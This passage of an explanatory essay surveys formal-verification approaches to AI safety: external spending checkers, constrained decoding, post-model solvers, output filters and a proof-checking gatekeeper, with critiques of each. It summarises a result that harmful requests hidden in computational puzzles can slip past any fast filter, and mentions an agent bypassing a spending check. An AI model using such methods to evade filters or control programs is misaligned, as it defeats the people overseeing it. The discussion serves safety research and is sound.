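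The idea is harder to apply to people than to temperatures. Proving that an AI system won't manipulate its users would require a model of human psychology, and one commenter asks Ammann how to build one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. But if the set includes a dangerous reaction to every piece of advice, no advice can be proved safe, and excluding those reactions makes the guarantee depend on the assumption that users won't have them.

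A guarantee can hold for any number of steps if each step preserves a condition that a program can check. Suppose an agent may spend at most $100, and a separate program tracks the total and blocks any payment that would exceed it. If the agent cannot bypass the program, the limit holds after any number of payments, and the risk of failure doesn't build up with each one. The projection layer of Donti, Roderick and colleagues works on the same principle. Neither guarantee depends on the network choosing well, but the spending limit doesn't stop the agent from wasting the $100.

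### Constraints and checks around the model

These examples suggest leaving the language model unverified and restricting what it can output. Constrained decoding does this by giving zero probability, at each step, to every token that would break a chosen format. If a medical system must return a drug's name and a dose between 1 and 50 milligrams, the model cannot return other text or a dose of 500 milligrams. Unless a length limit cuts off the reply, its format is correct for every prompt, including jailbreaks.

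This guarantee concerns the form of the output, so it allows a dose of 50 milligrams even if the patient needs 5. It covers content only where a rule can express the requirement, as the upper limit of 50 does here. A format that leaves no room for a refusal can also do harm, because the model then has to give a dose even when it would otherwise have declined the request.

Placing a solver after the model has similar limits. Suppose a language model turns a request for a meeting timetable into a list of constraints, and a solver finds a timetable that provably satisfies them. If the user asked for no meetings before ten and the model wrote "no meetings after ten", the timetable will satisfy the list but not the user's request. Eric Wong, who developed the convex relaxation with Kolter, now works on related questions for large pretrained models, including how to certify that a chain of reasoning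 is correct and how to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Certifying a chain of reasoning can show that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true.

Filters classify content directly. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a filter must accept or reject a prompt or reply quickly and with little computation, while the model may reason at length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve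 the puzzle and find the request, but the filter cannot detect that there is one.

A second theorem describes cases in which no efficient filter on the model's replies can recognise harmful ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety without access to the model's internal workings.

Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as a theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Their results rule out a general proof that some fast filter works for every model, but do not establish that filters fail for any particular model in use. Erase-and-check is consistent with their theorems, because its certificate covers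 only a narrow set of prompts.

Omohundro's alternative is a gatekeeper, a simple program between the AI system and the world. The AI system must supply a proof with each answer, and the gatekeeper lets the answer through only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be small however large the model is. This avoids the difficulty in the second theorem of Ball and colleagues, which assumes that nobody has direct access to the measure of harm. A gatekeeper works only where someone has specified the requirement exactly, and it rejects any answer without a proof, including harmless ones.

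The effort of producing proofs used to be a serious objection, but it is becoming a weaker one as AI systems do more of the work. Specifying what to prove remains harder, as a dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows. Hatfield-Dodds understood an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro as requiring these machines to prove that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answers that they meant the machine would only have to prove that a sequence is on a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. That guarantee is realistic, but the safety of the listed sequences still depends on the board.

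No comparable list exists for ordinary conversation. A critic who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted writes that the approach suits "well-understood closed domains, excluding e.g. natural language". Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges readers to be "extremely skeptical" of claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Despite the name "guaranteed safe AI", Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment as part of a wider portfolio, not that it would solve all AI risk. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI systems only for tasks with formally checkable answers.
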